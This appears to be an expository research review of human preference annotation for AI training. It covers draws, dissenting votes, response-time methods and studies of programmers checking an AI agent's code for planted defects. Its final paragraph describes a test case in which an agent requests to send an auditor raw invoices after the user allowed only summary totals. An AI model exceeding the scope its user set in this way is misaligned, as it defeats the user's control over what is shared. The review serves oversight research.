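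The best evidence on what ties mean comes from arenas, websites where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Arenas usually rank models with systems like chess ratings, in which a draw moves points from the higher-rated model to the lower-rated one. This assumes that a draw is evidence that the models are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on about 160,000 comparisons, of which 30% to 40% were draws.

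Ratings predicted later results slightly better when draws didn't change them. With Elo, the chess rating system, accuracy on one dataset rose from 43.9% to 45.0%, even though the test still included draws. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen results made almost no difference, so the improvement didn't come from using less data.

Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 user requests for difficulty and subjectivity. Compared with other requests, draws were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest requests and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective ones. The gap between the two competing models' ratings had little effect on the chance of a draw.

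Many draws therefore probably mean that both models answered an easy question correctly, which is almost the opposite of doubt. But the analysis puts all draws in one category, so it can't show how many users rejected both answers. An organisation using draws to find defects would at least need to separate "both good" from "both bad".

A low rate of abstention doesn't prove that annotators had few doubts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites survey research in which answers shifted dramatically once people could say "I don't know". Without that option, people with no opinion may answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

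### One vote against four

A majority vote also hides dissent. Suppose five reviewers independently check 10,000 items, of which 100 are defective. As in the earlier signal detection example, each reviewer flags 31% of the defective items and 2% of the sound ones. The table shows the expected vote counts, rounded.

| Reviewers who flag the item | Defective items | Sound items | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|
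| None | 16 | 8,949 | 0.2% |
| One | 35 | 913 | 3.7% |
| Two | 32 | 37 | 46% |
| Three or more | 18 | 1 | 96% |

An item approved by 4 votes to 1 is about 21 times as likely to be defective as one approved unanimously, but a majority vote approves both. The majority catches only 18 defects, fewer than the 31 that one reviewer would catch alone, because most reviewers miss most defects and usually outvote those who notice a problem. Sending every item with one or two flags to second review would give the organisation another chance to catch 67 defects, and it would have to read about 15 items for each defect.

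The calculation assumes that people flag sound items only by accident. Suppose instead that 30% of the sound items involve matters of taste, and that each reviewer has a 30% chance of objecting to any given one of these. The share of defective items among those with a single flag then falls from 3.7% to 2%. Second reviewers would have to read 50 items to find each defect, instead of 27.

Unanimous approval is also weaker evidence when there are few raters. Aroyo and colleagues note that most annotation tasks use only three to five raters per conversation. About a third of the DICES ratings were "unsafe". If a third of all raters would object to a conversation, a panel of three would include no objectors about 30% of the time.

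### Disagreement within one person

An annotator who prefers answer A overall but marks answer B as more truthful has recorded a reservation about A, but the usual training record leaves it out.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares MultiPref annotators' marks on individual criteria with their overall choices. When annotators marked one answer better on at least one criterion and no worse on the others, their overall choice contradicted those marks in only 16 of 2,707 cases (0.6%). When the researchers replaced each annotator's marks with the average of the other three annotators' marks, the contradictions rose to 780 (28.8%).

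A verdict that contradicts the annotator's own marks is therefore rare enough to be worth checking. It may be a slip, or the annotator may have cared about something the form left out. Verdicts contradict other people's marks much more often, which suggests that an organisation shouldn't treat a mismatch between one person's truthfulness marks and another's overall verdict as hidden doubt.

Conflicts between criteria are more common. MultiPref has 73 pairs on which all four annotators agreed about which answer was better on each criterion, and in 23 of them the criteria favoured different answers. This can happen without any annotator being careless or mistaken. If A is more helpful and B is more truthful, the better answer depends on how much each quality matters, and Pan and colleagues point out that many scoring guides don't specify this.

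They also analysed HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compare models on four criteria and then name an overall winner. In 238 comparisons, one model was worse on the "trust, ethics and safety" criterion but better on the other three. Raters named an overall winner in 225 of these, and the published counts imply that they chose the model with the worse safety mark 211 times (94%). The marks only compared two models, so the winners weren't necessarily unsafe. Still, keeping only the overall choices would discard those safety marks.

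### Why annotators disagree

Differences in taste account for much of the disagreement in preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that annotators favoured different answers in about 39% of pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2. These figures exclude pairs with only ties or slight preferences. The researchers then read a sample of the split pairs and recorded the likely causes of disagreement, and a pair could have more than one. The table lists some of these causes.

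| Likely cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing and similar tasks | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

The last row matters most for finding defects. Errors can split annotators because only some notice the problem, or because they disagree about how serious it is. But the table doesn't give a likelihood ratio, since the researchers didn't do the same analysis for pairs on which annotators agreed.

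Expertise is another possible source of disagreement, but experts often disagree among themselves. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reports that the two experts on a MultiPref pair gave different labels 50.1% of the time. Among the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the two groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time. They chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these pairs, producing a 2–2 tie that a majority vote can't settle.

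In safety work, people may notice the same thing but apply different thresholds to it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts that some annotators called hate speech and others called merely offensive. The annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels. Two people's highlighted words overlapped about as much when their labels differed (0.59 on average) as when their labels matched (0.57), on a scale where 1 means identical selections. The annotators therefore seem more likely to have had different thresholds than to have missed something that another annotator saw. Some labels could still be mistakes, because two people can highlight the same insult even if one of them misunderstands the guidelines.

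Some annotators disagree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues found one who had rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In a dataset of harm ratings, people gave scores more than 30 points apart to 16.7% of the pairs of requests that meant the same thing but were worded differently. If someone this inconsistent casts the only vote against an answer, they might easily have voted the other way a week later.

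Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so inconsistency wasn't just random variation that averages out. This doesn't show that the stricter annotators were right, because someone could be perfectly consistent by rating every request 100 regardless of its content.

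DICES shows how much dissent a majority vote can discard. The researchers counted a rater as calling a conversation unsafe if they answered "yes" to any of the 16 questions. But under a majority vote, a conversation that 45 of the 104 raters considered unsafe could still be labeled "safe". The crowd's majority label differed from that of Google's safety experts for 34% of the conversations. In most of these (30% of all conversations), the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". Some of the outvoted raters probably noticed the same problems as the experts. But the experts had also written the rating guidelines, so they may have applied a stricter standard to the same evidence.

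### Noise to remove or information to keep

Many developers treat disagreement as noise. The HelpSteer3 team collected three to five annotations per item, kept the three that agreed most closely, and discarded the item if even those were far apart. The team reasoned that such items were too subjective or that annotators had missed something important. *RE-PO* (2025) keeps the disputed items but estimates how reliable each of MultiPref's 227 annotators is and accounts for this in training. Models trained this way did better on an automatic benchmark than models trained conventionally.

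Other researchers want to keep the disagreement. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, argues that majority voting silences minority groups, especially in judgements about safety and toxicity where no universal answer exists. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) calls for preference datasets to preserve differences in values, though it concedes that these differences are hard to tell apart from errors in practice. Some evidence suggests that the spread of votes carries information. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), soft labels from crowd votes on objects in images matched experts' estimates of how likely each label was to be right.

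These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the right way to handle disagreement depends on its cause. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, recommend better training and quality control when annotators misunderstand the task, clearer rules when the policy is ambiguous, and deliberation when people hold different values. When only one person has noticed a defect, someone needs to look at the defect itself.

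The case for removing disagreement is strongest when only averages matter. In Jha's study, experts and crowdworkers ranked six models identically despite disagreeing about many individual answers, although Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one model would change place if there were ten. Second review can't rely on errors cancelling out in an average. Keeping each annotator's labels also takes little effort and lets developers take a majority later. HelpSteer2 originally came with only combined scores, and Zhang and colleagues needed its creators' support to release the individual ones.

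Statistics alone may not reveal whether a lone dissenter is perceptive or careless. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method that separates consistent differences between groups from spam, and reports that standard methods can make good annotators with minority views look incompetent. In simulations, the method recovered most of the minority group's labels. But it needs several people from the minority to label an item, so it does not cover a reviewer who is the only one to spot a bug.

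Asking annotators to explain their labels can help identify errors. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 items that earlier annotators had disagreed about. For each item, they judged whether a statement followed from a passage, contradicted it or did neither, and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons without names and judged whether each reason made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still thought their own reason made sense.

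Annotators compared a passage saying that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each with the statement that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because 5 cents isn't $5, but later rejected that reason, presumably because the passage gives only the lowest price. Two of the other annotators still accepted it. Across the dataset, 129 of 878 labels (15%) were counted as errors because their own annotators later rejected the reasons for them. Without these labels, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect. Much of the remaining disagreement was therefore between annotators who had reconsidered their labels and stood by them.

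The first round took each annotator about three minutes per item and the second just under two. A company could limit the extra time by holding a second round only when the vote was split, and by asking the dissenter for a reason and then showing that reason to the others. In the example with five reviewers, this approach would cover most of the defects but miss the 16 that nobody flagged.

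## Response time in training from human preferences

Asking annotators to explain their choices takes extra work, but software can log how long each choice took with almost no effort. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to train reward models on response times as well as choices. They want to measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another, not whether anyone suspected a defect, but their methods put annotators' hesitation directly into training.

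### From direction to strength

When a labeller picks answer A over answer B, the choice shows which answer they prefer but not how strongly. If 100 people judged the same pair, the size of the majority would indicate the strength of the preference, but most pairs in preference datasets get only a few judgements.

Even repeated choices reveal little about how strong a preference is when nearly everyone chooses the same way. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip almost every product it recommends. The shop can't tell from the skips which products a customer mildly dislikes and which they would never buy.

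The drift-diffusion model suggests a solution, because it predicts that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the model implies that

strength = average choice / average response time,

in units where the limit is 1. The table shows what the model predicts for four strengths.

| Strength of preference | Chance of choosing the preferred answer | Mean time |
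|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.97 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

Choices barely distinguish a preference strength of 2 from a strength of 3, but the mean response time falls by almost a third. For the two weak preferences, the times are nearly the same and the choices are more informative. Li and colleagues likewise found that response times helped with strong preferences and added little for weak ones. This is a problem for anyone hoping to learn about doubt, because response times are least informative about differences among the choices that people hesitate over.

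Li and colleagues designed their method for a system that asks one person a series of questions and must find the best option within a fixed total time. The system can repeat a question, average the choices and the response times, and divide the average choice by the average time.

### When each pair appears only once

Preference datasets for language models rarely allow such averaging. Developers have to predict the average time for each pair from its content, and any mistake in the prediction distorts the estimated strength. Sawarni and colleagues designed a training loss that is less sensitive to these mistakes:

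loss = (*Y* − (*T* − *t*)*r*₀ − *rt*)²

Here *Y* is the choice (+1 or −1), *T* is the time it took, and *t* is the predicted average time. The developers first make a rough estimate, *r*₀, of the score difference, for example from choices alone. They then look for the *r* that minimizes the average loss.

Suppose the true score difference is 1, so that the average choice and the average time are both 0.76, but the developers predict a time of 0.70. Dividing 0.76 by 0.70 would give a score difference of 1.09, which is 9% too high. If their rough estimate of the score difference is 1.1, the extra term subtracts about 0.07 from the average choice before the division, and the result is 0.99. The remaining error is proportional to the product of the errors in the predicted time and the rough estimate.

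Sawarni and colleagues prove that with enough data, their method learns as fast as it would if the developers knew the true average response time for every pair. For linear reward models, they also show that the error from learning from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while their method's error grows only polynomially. These guarantees assume that people follow the drift-diffusion model and share the same preferences.

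### Ranking choices by speed

ResponseRank (Kaufmann et al., 2025) needs much weaker assumptions. It requires only that faster choices tend to reflect stronger preferences within a group of comparable choices, such as those one annotator makes on texts of similar length. Comparing choices within these groups keeps a naturally slow annotator from appearing to have weak preferences about everything.

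Kaufmann and colleagues illustrate the method with four comparisons from one such group. The last column gives examples of strengths a reward model might learn.

| Comparison | Choice | Response time | Learned strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.2 seconds | 1.7 |
| 2 | A | 1.7 seconds | 1.0 |
| 3 | B | 1.7 seconds | 0.9 |
| 4 | B | 2.3 seconds | 0.5 |
| Anchor | none | none | 0 |

The method first puts the chosen answer first in every pair, so a positive strength always means that the reward model agrees with the annotator. It then ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds an artificial "anchor" with a strength of 0 at the bottom. (Comparisons 2 and 3 are tied, and in real training the software would put them in separate rankings.)

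Training makes this ranking as probable as possible. The probability that comparison 1 comes first is its share of the total when each strength *s* is converted to e^*s*:

e^1.7 / (e^1.7 + e^1.0 + e^0.9 + e^0.5 + e^0) = 41%

The same calculation gives comparison 2 a 35% chance of coming next, comparison 3 a 48% chance of following it, and comparison 4 a 62% chance of beating the anchor. Multiplying all four chances gives the ranking a probability of about 4.3%. If the reward model had given the fastest choice a strength of 0.5 and the slowest 1.7, it would still have agreed with all four choices, but the ranking's probability would be only 0.7%. Training therefore favours the first set of strengths.

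With only one comparison in a group, the calculation reduces to the usual formula for training reward models on choices. Developers can therefore mix choices that have response times with choices that don't.

### Anonymous and unfamiliar labellers

Many datasets don't identify their labellers, so developers can't compare response times from the same person. Choices alone can then misrepresent the group's average preference. Suppose 70% of labellers prefer answer A with a strength of 1, and 30% prefer B with a strength of 3. The average preference favours B by 0.2, but about 62% of the choices go to A, and a reward model trained on them would score A higher. Choices of B take 0.43 units of time on average and choices of A take 0.76, which indicates that the preferences for B are stronger.

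Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and response times together can recover the average preference, even if each person makes only one choice. Their method gives faster choices more weight. With a limit of 1, their formula gives a choice made in 0.5 units of time about six times the weight of one made in 1 unit.

The method assumes all labellers share one limit, which it estimates from the response times, but Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary between people and over time. The hurried reviewer in the earlier example averaged 0.09 units on a hard item and was right only 57% of the time. If developers assumed the careful reviewer's limit of 1, the method would count a choice that fast ten times as much as one made in 0.5 units, so careless choices could outweigh careful ones.

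A related problem is predicting the preferences of someone who wasn't in the training data. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) have a model predict a new person's next choice from a few examples of their choices, without retraining. They prove that a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind most language models, can't do this correctly for everyone from choices alone, however many examples it gets. Choices compress strong preferences, as the table of strengths shows, and the model has no general way to reverse the compression. Dividing average choices by average response times removes the compression, but the proof relies on averaging over many people who have the same preferences and answer the same questions.

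### Results with simulated and laboratory times

Most of the evidence comes from simulated response times. Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's preferences between AI-generated images, but they used only its prompts and images. They took the "true" preferences from an existing reward model and simulated both the choices and the response times with a drift-diffusion model. Li and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of real choices, then simulated new answers from the fitted models.

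In both studies, using response times along with choices worked better than using choices alone. But the simulations assume that response speed is linked to preference strength. They show that the methods can exploit this link if it exists, but they don't establish that it exists for human labellers.

ResponseRank's simulations are a more useful test because they include annotators who work at different speeds. With response times simulated by a drift-diffusion model, the reward model predicted 77.7% of new choices correctly when it learned from both choices and times, compared with 76.3% when it learned from choices alone. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked all the times together instead of by group, which doesn't allow for differences in speed, accuracy fell to 69.9%, lower than with choices alone.

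Two of the methods also did better than choices alone on real response times from laboratory experiments. Echenique and colleagues used 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum today and $10 later. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the direction of the average preference, their method scored 0.998, and choices alone scored 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement was consistent but small, because choices alone already scored close to 1.

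Sun and colleagues used data from an experiment in which 42 people chose between pairs of foods without knowing which food in the chosen pair they would get. With 16 example choices from people who weren't in the training data, response times raised the accuracy of predictions from 63.1% to 70.5%. This is the most encouraging result with real response times, but the experiment was small and its questions were short and simple, whereas a labeller comparing two 500-word answers has far more to read.

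### Real annotation times

Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResponseRank on MultiPref, which includes real annotation times for pairs of AI answers. They trained reward models on the same choices with different indicators of preference strength, repeated the training 30 times, and scored the models on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models.

| Information used to rank choices | RewardBench 2 score | Difference from choices only |
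|---|---|---|
| None (choices only) | 52.6 | |
| Response time | 47.2 | −5.4 |
| Random order | 47.7 | −4.9 |
| Stated strength ("clear" or "slight") | 53.2 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Agreement among four annotators | 55.6 | +3.0 |

Reward models trained with real response times did about as well as those trained with a random ranking, and both did worse than one trained on choices alone.

On held-out MultiPref data, the response-time model beat the choices-only model, 72.4% to 70.9%. But the random ranking scored 72.2%, so nearly all of the gain came from the training method, not the response times. Without the random ranking as a control, a company could easily have concluded that response times had caused the improvement.

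Agreement was the most useful indicator. With it, the reward model matched the choices-only score on RewardBench 2 using about 30% fewer pairs. But each pair needed four judgements instead of one, so reaching the same score took nearly three times as many judgements.

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the response times failed because MultiPref's annotation form was long. The recorded time covers the extra ratings and the reasons as well as the choice, so someone who knew at once that A was better might have spent three minutes explaining why.

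According to the paper's appendix, the researchers compared each annotator's response times only with that annotator's own times on texts of similar length, using eight length groups. They also ranked choices in pairs, which limits the damage from a wrong order. They describe no step for removing extreme times, such as when an annotator took a phone call. Ranking reduces the effect of these times, because a three-hour delay counts the same as a one-second delay, but an extreme time can still put two choices in the wrong order.

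Better cleaning might not have made the response times useful, though. For a typical annotator, time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement, the best available indicator of preference strength. Within the length groups, the correlation with agreement weakened to −0.05. Part of the already weak link between time and preference strength therefore came from text length, which developers can measure without timing anyone. Kaufmann and colleagues also suggest that some fast annotators may have done poor work, which would make careless choices look like strong preferences.

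A simpler labelling form would be a fairer test. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), a study of everyday reasoning, recorded reading time and choosing time separately for 162 people. Participants read a sentence with a blank, then pressed the space bar to reveal two ways of filling it. A labelling form could similarly show both answers first and reveal the choice buttons only when the labeller is ready. Some labellers would decide while still reading, so the choosing time would miss part of the decision, but it would at least exclude time spent on the explanations.

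Few datasets would allow such a test. In May 2026, Echenique and colleagues observed that standard datasets for aligning language models don't yet log response times. MultiPref is a partial exception, since it records the total time per pair. Practice seems to have changed little since May. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a November study of AI-written stories, logged how long annotators spent on each pair, but only to monitor the quality of their work. Each time covered six separate choices, so training on these times would raise the same problem as training on MultiPref's.

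### Close answers and hidden defects

Even perfect timing data would not show that a labeller who chose slowly had sensed a defect in either answer. All these methods treat a slow choice as a weak preference, and a labeller may have a weak preference because both answers are excellent.

A suspected defect can also make a choice faster. A labeller who notices that answer B cites an invented court case may pick answer A immediately. If both answers cite the case, the labeller may hesitate, or may ignore the problem and quickly pick the better-written answer. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, a labeller may not have a stable preference, in which case a pause might just be the time it takes to form one.

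Suppose a labeller picks A slowly because something about it seems wrong. ResponseRank would place that choice near the bottom of its ranking but still above the anchor, so the reward model would learn that A is slightly better than B. The labeller's doubt would reduce A's learned advantage over B but would not be recorded as a sign that A might be defective.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden". In a close comparison, the answers are about equally good. In a hidden one, the difference is large but takes effort to see, like a subtle security hole in otherwise tidy code. In Xing's model,

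log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × difference,

where the default covers habits such as favouring longer answers, and the difference is how much better A would seem after careful thought. With no default, a difference of 0.2 and attention of 1 give A a 55% chance. A difference of 4 and attention of 0.05 also give A a 55% chance. Choices alone can't separate the two cases, and a standard reward model would treat both as close.

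Low attention also makes the better answer hard to identify. By Xing's formula, picking the better answer in this example with at most a 5% chance of error requires more than 80 independent judgements. Most preference datasets have between one and five per comparison.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, answer A is the best, B is second and C is the worst, but people notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the other differences. Suppose they choose A over B 52.5% of the time, A over C 52.5% of the time, and B over C 62% of the time. A standard reward model would score B above A, even though most people preferred A when comparing the two.

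Xing found some sign of this in votes from the model-comparison site Chatbot Arena. The results for different pairs of models fit a single scale less well than they should have, and chance was an unlikely explanation (*p* = 0.008). The estimated mismatch was largest for coding, where judging an answer may take more attention. But combining votes from different people and prompts can produce the same pattern, so this isn't direct evidence of hidden defects.

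Response time doesn't necessarily distinguish a small difference that people see clearly from a large one that they barely notice. If low attention only slows the build-up of evidence, the drift-diffusion model predicts the same average time for both. Response time could distinguish them only if people search for hidden differences in some other way, such as by rereading a suspicious passage. Xing uses data from a perception task to illustrate how response times and gaze can add information to choices, but leaves their use in reward learning for future work.

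### An experiment to separate them

To test whether labellers slow down for defects, researchers could plant the same error in both answers of a pair, such as changing the date of a treaty from 1919 to 1921. This would make both answers worse by about the same amount without changing their length. The researchers would do this for some pairs that are close in quality and some that are far apart, and randomly assign each labeller the sound or the faulty version of a pair.

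| Pair of answers | If time reflects only closeness | If labellers also slow down for defects |
|---|---|---|
| Close, both sound | Slow | Slow |
| Close, same error in both | Equally slow | Slower |
| Far apart, both sound | Fast | Fast |
| Far apart, same error in both | Equally fast | Slower |

The form should record reading time and choice time separately, since a labeller might pause at a wrong date while reading. It should also let labellers report an error after choosing. Slower responses from labellers who reported nothing would be evidence of unreported doubt, provided the errors hadn't changed which answer labellers preferred.

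To test whether slow choices can reveal important differences that labellers miss, researchers could take pairs of answers on which labellers were evenly split and show them to a new group along with an expert's fact-check. If the new group is also split, the answers are probably close. If nearly everyone now prefers the same answer, the first group missed something important. The researchers could then check whether the first group took longer over the pairs with missed differences than over close pairs of similar length. If it didn't, slow choices would not help find the pairs where a fact-check matters most.

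## How people behave when they check an AI agent's work

Dissanayake and colleagues planted errors in AI-written code and recorded how 36 programmers behaved while checking it. Each programmer worked through six short Python tasks while software logged their typing and mouse movements, smart glasses tracked their eyes, and a watch took physiological readings. If people who miss an AI agent's mistake have usually sensed that something was wrong, some of these measurements should reflect it.

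### Six tasks with a coding agent

In each task, a coding agent wrote one function for software such as a gym's booking system. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. The code had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could hand it over. Participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

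Each participant got two tasks with correct code, two with a defect that made the checks fail, and two with a silent defect that the checks missed. Of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results, participants fixed the defect in 28 (39%) and handed over faulty code in the other 43.

| Function | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence (out of 5) | Mean minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 |
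| List who attended each class | Drops people who attend a second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 |
| Show each machine's status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 |
| Order the waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 |

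Participants' confidence had little relation to their success. Their average confidence was 4.08 on the overlapping classes task, where 11 of 12 handed over faulty code, and 3.83 on the tags task, where half fixed the problem. Time spent didn't predict success across tasks any better, because participants spent longer on the overlapping classes task than on the bills task, where most found the defect.

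### What the signals showed

Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 79% of the misses (34 of 43). On average, people who missed a defect were slightly less confident than people who fixed one, by 0.18 points in the first round of three tasks and 0.28 in the second. Participants saw how their first three solutions had done before starting the next three, but their average confidence on silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, but the less experienced participants weren't correspondingly less confident.

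Time separated the two outcomes much better. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 when they missed it. They went without typing for 62% of the time when they fixed it and 43% when they missed it. That gap is 1.29 standard deviations. By the formula used earlier for lie detection, it would correctly sort about 74% of tasks into fixed and missed, given equal numbers of each.

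The reviewers who missed a defect worked faster than those who caught one, so slowness is a poor sign of unreported doubt. A company that sent slow handovers to second review would tend to recheck code that the first reviewer had already repaired.

Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. People who gave high ratings in general were no more thorough than others, but a change from a person's own usual rating was informative. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. However, they gave these ratings after the task, so finding a bug may have convinced some of them that they had been thorough.

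The eye-tracking results were unreliable. Across all participants, those who fixed a defect made fewer fixations a minute than those who missed it (147 compared with 167), but the 16 who fixed one defect and missed another made more when they succeeded. These measures were averaged over a whole task, whereas the radiology studies timed looks at a particular nodule, so a brief pause over the faulty line could easily have disappeared in the average. The watch's heart and breathing measures showed no reliable difference between fixed and missed defects, or between faulty and correct code.

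### Where the checks went wrong

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced what participants did in each of the 71 tasks, using their messages to the agent, the examples they ran and video from the glasses.

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made a generic extra check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
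| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect without fixing it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

The billing task shows how the stages differ. Asking the agent to "check the code" is generic. Testing a cancelled charge is more specific, but it wouldn't reveal that the function ignores refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero but the faulty code returns the full charge. The participant then has to notice that the total is wrong.

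In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect, they never produced evidence that could have exposed it. Most of them had made some effort. One explained that when the test cases and the required checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." Thirty-four participants who missed a defect were also highly confident, though not necessarily on the same tasks.

The second-round results suggest that participants had mainly lacked an idea of what to look for. They were no more likely than in the first round to go beyond the required checks, but their extra checks were more useful. They fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, and recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. Practice may explain some of this improvement.

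A visible failure may also make people more attentive for a short time. When a silent defect came straight after a task whose checks had failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is a hint at most. It would fit with an earlier set of interviews, in which one user told the researchers that discovering an invented citation "snapped me out of it".

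### The time it takes to find a defect

The extra five minutes may be a result of finding the defect rather than the reason for finding it, because someone who notices the missing refunds has to rewrite the code or ask the agent to do so, and then run the checks again. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 4.1 minutes of typing for fixed defects and 3.3 for missed ones, so typing accounts for only about 0.8 of the extra five minutes. Participants could have spent the rest thinking about the requirements or waiting for the agent to make the repair.

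In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 programmers short Python functions, each with an AI-written assertion. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of the result and raises an error if it isn't. Participants judged whether the assertion described the function correctly, without having to repair anything. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the wrong ones.

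| Assertion | Mean time when accepted | Mean time when rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 103 seconds | 108 seconds |
| Wrong | 97 seconds | 123 seconds |

Catching a wrong assertion still took 27% longer than missing it, compared with 86% longer in the coding tasks. Repairs therefore probably explain a good part of the larger gap, though the two tasks differ in many other ways. Even the smaller gap may not mean that patience helps people catch errors. When ten other programmers thought aloud over similar assertions, they often confirmed a suspicion by working through an example that would break the assertion, which also takes time.

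The column of accepted assertions matters most for second review. Participants took slightly less time on average to accept wrong assertions (97 seconds) than correct ones (103 seconds). Reviewers who hesitated over a hidden flaw before accepting it should have been slower, so the average times show no sign of such hesitation.

For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could control the errors. Workers spent 55 seconds on average on a table whether they judged it rightly or wrongly, and about as long on tables with a wrong figure as on tables with a correct one.

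This comparison is cruder, because the wrong judgements include false alarms as well as missed errors. Pooling Kaufman and Murali's times the same way shrinks their 26-second gap between catching and missing errors to about 10 seconds between right and wrong judgements. So Beck and colleagues' averages could hide a similar gap between catches and misses. They are still evidence against using raw response time to find mistakes, because an organisation that doesn't know which figures are wrong can't separate judgements about wrong figures from judgements about correct ones.

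Workers who spent more time on the whole job did somewhat better in Beck and colleagues' statistical models, which adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI. They missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. Without those adjustments, total time had almost no correlation with accuracy (below 0.04). Accuracy depended far more on what the worker had to know. Workers correctly judged 82% of figures with a mistyped digit, but only 31% of those that broke a reporting rule, even though the rules were on the screen.

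### How sure people are about AI output

Kaufman and Murali's participants were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Their average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether the assertion was correct or wrong and whether they judged it rightly or wrongly. An AI-written comment that left out part of what the assertion required raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment. Participants were less accurate with these incomplete comments than with exact ones.

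Participants also rated how completely each assertion captured the function's behaviour, and they gave wrong assertions lower marks, 2.35 on average compared with 2.66. They may have sensed a weakness that they couldn't identify as an error. However, the average for wrong assertions includes those that participants rejected, and these may account for the whole difference. Comparing only the accepted assertions would show whether a low completeness mark is useful to a second reviewer.

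How people reached their judgement may be a better sign of whether they were right than how sure they felt. In the think-aloud sessions, the ten programmers made 50 judgements, and 11 were wrong. Intuition played a part in seven of the wrong judgements and five of the 39 right ones, a likelihood ratio of about 5. These numbers are small and come from only five functions, which the researchers chose to cover a range of difficulty. But a form could ask reviewers whether they worked through an example or went by how the item looked, which is easier to answer honestly than a question about confidence.

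Better displays can make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking an agent that uses a web browser. In one test, 12 people found errors faster with a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than with the old display. In another study in the paper, people who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying the agent's process had been "reasonable".

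In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether more evidence helps people judge an agent's requests. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor report.csv, which contains the raw invoices. A reviewer who sees only the request has no particular reason to be suspicious.

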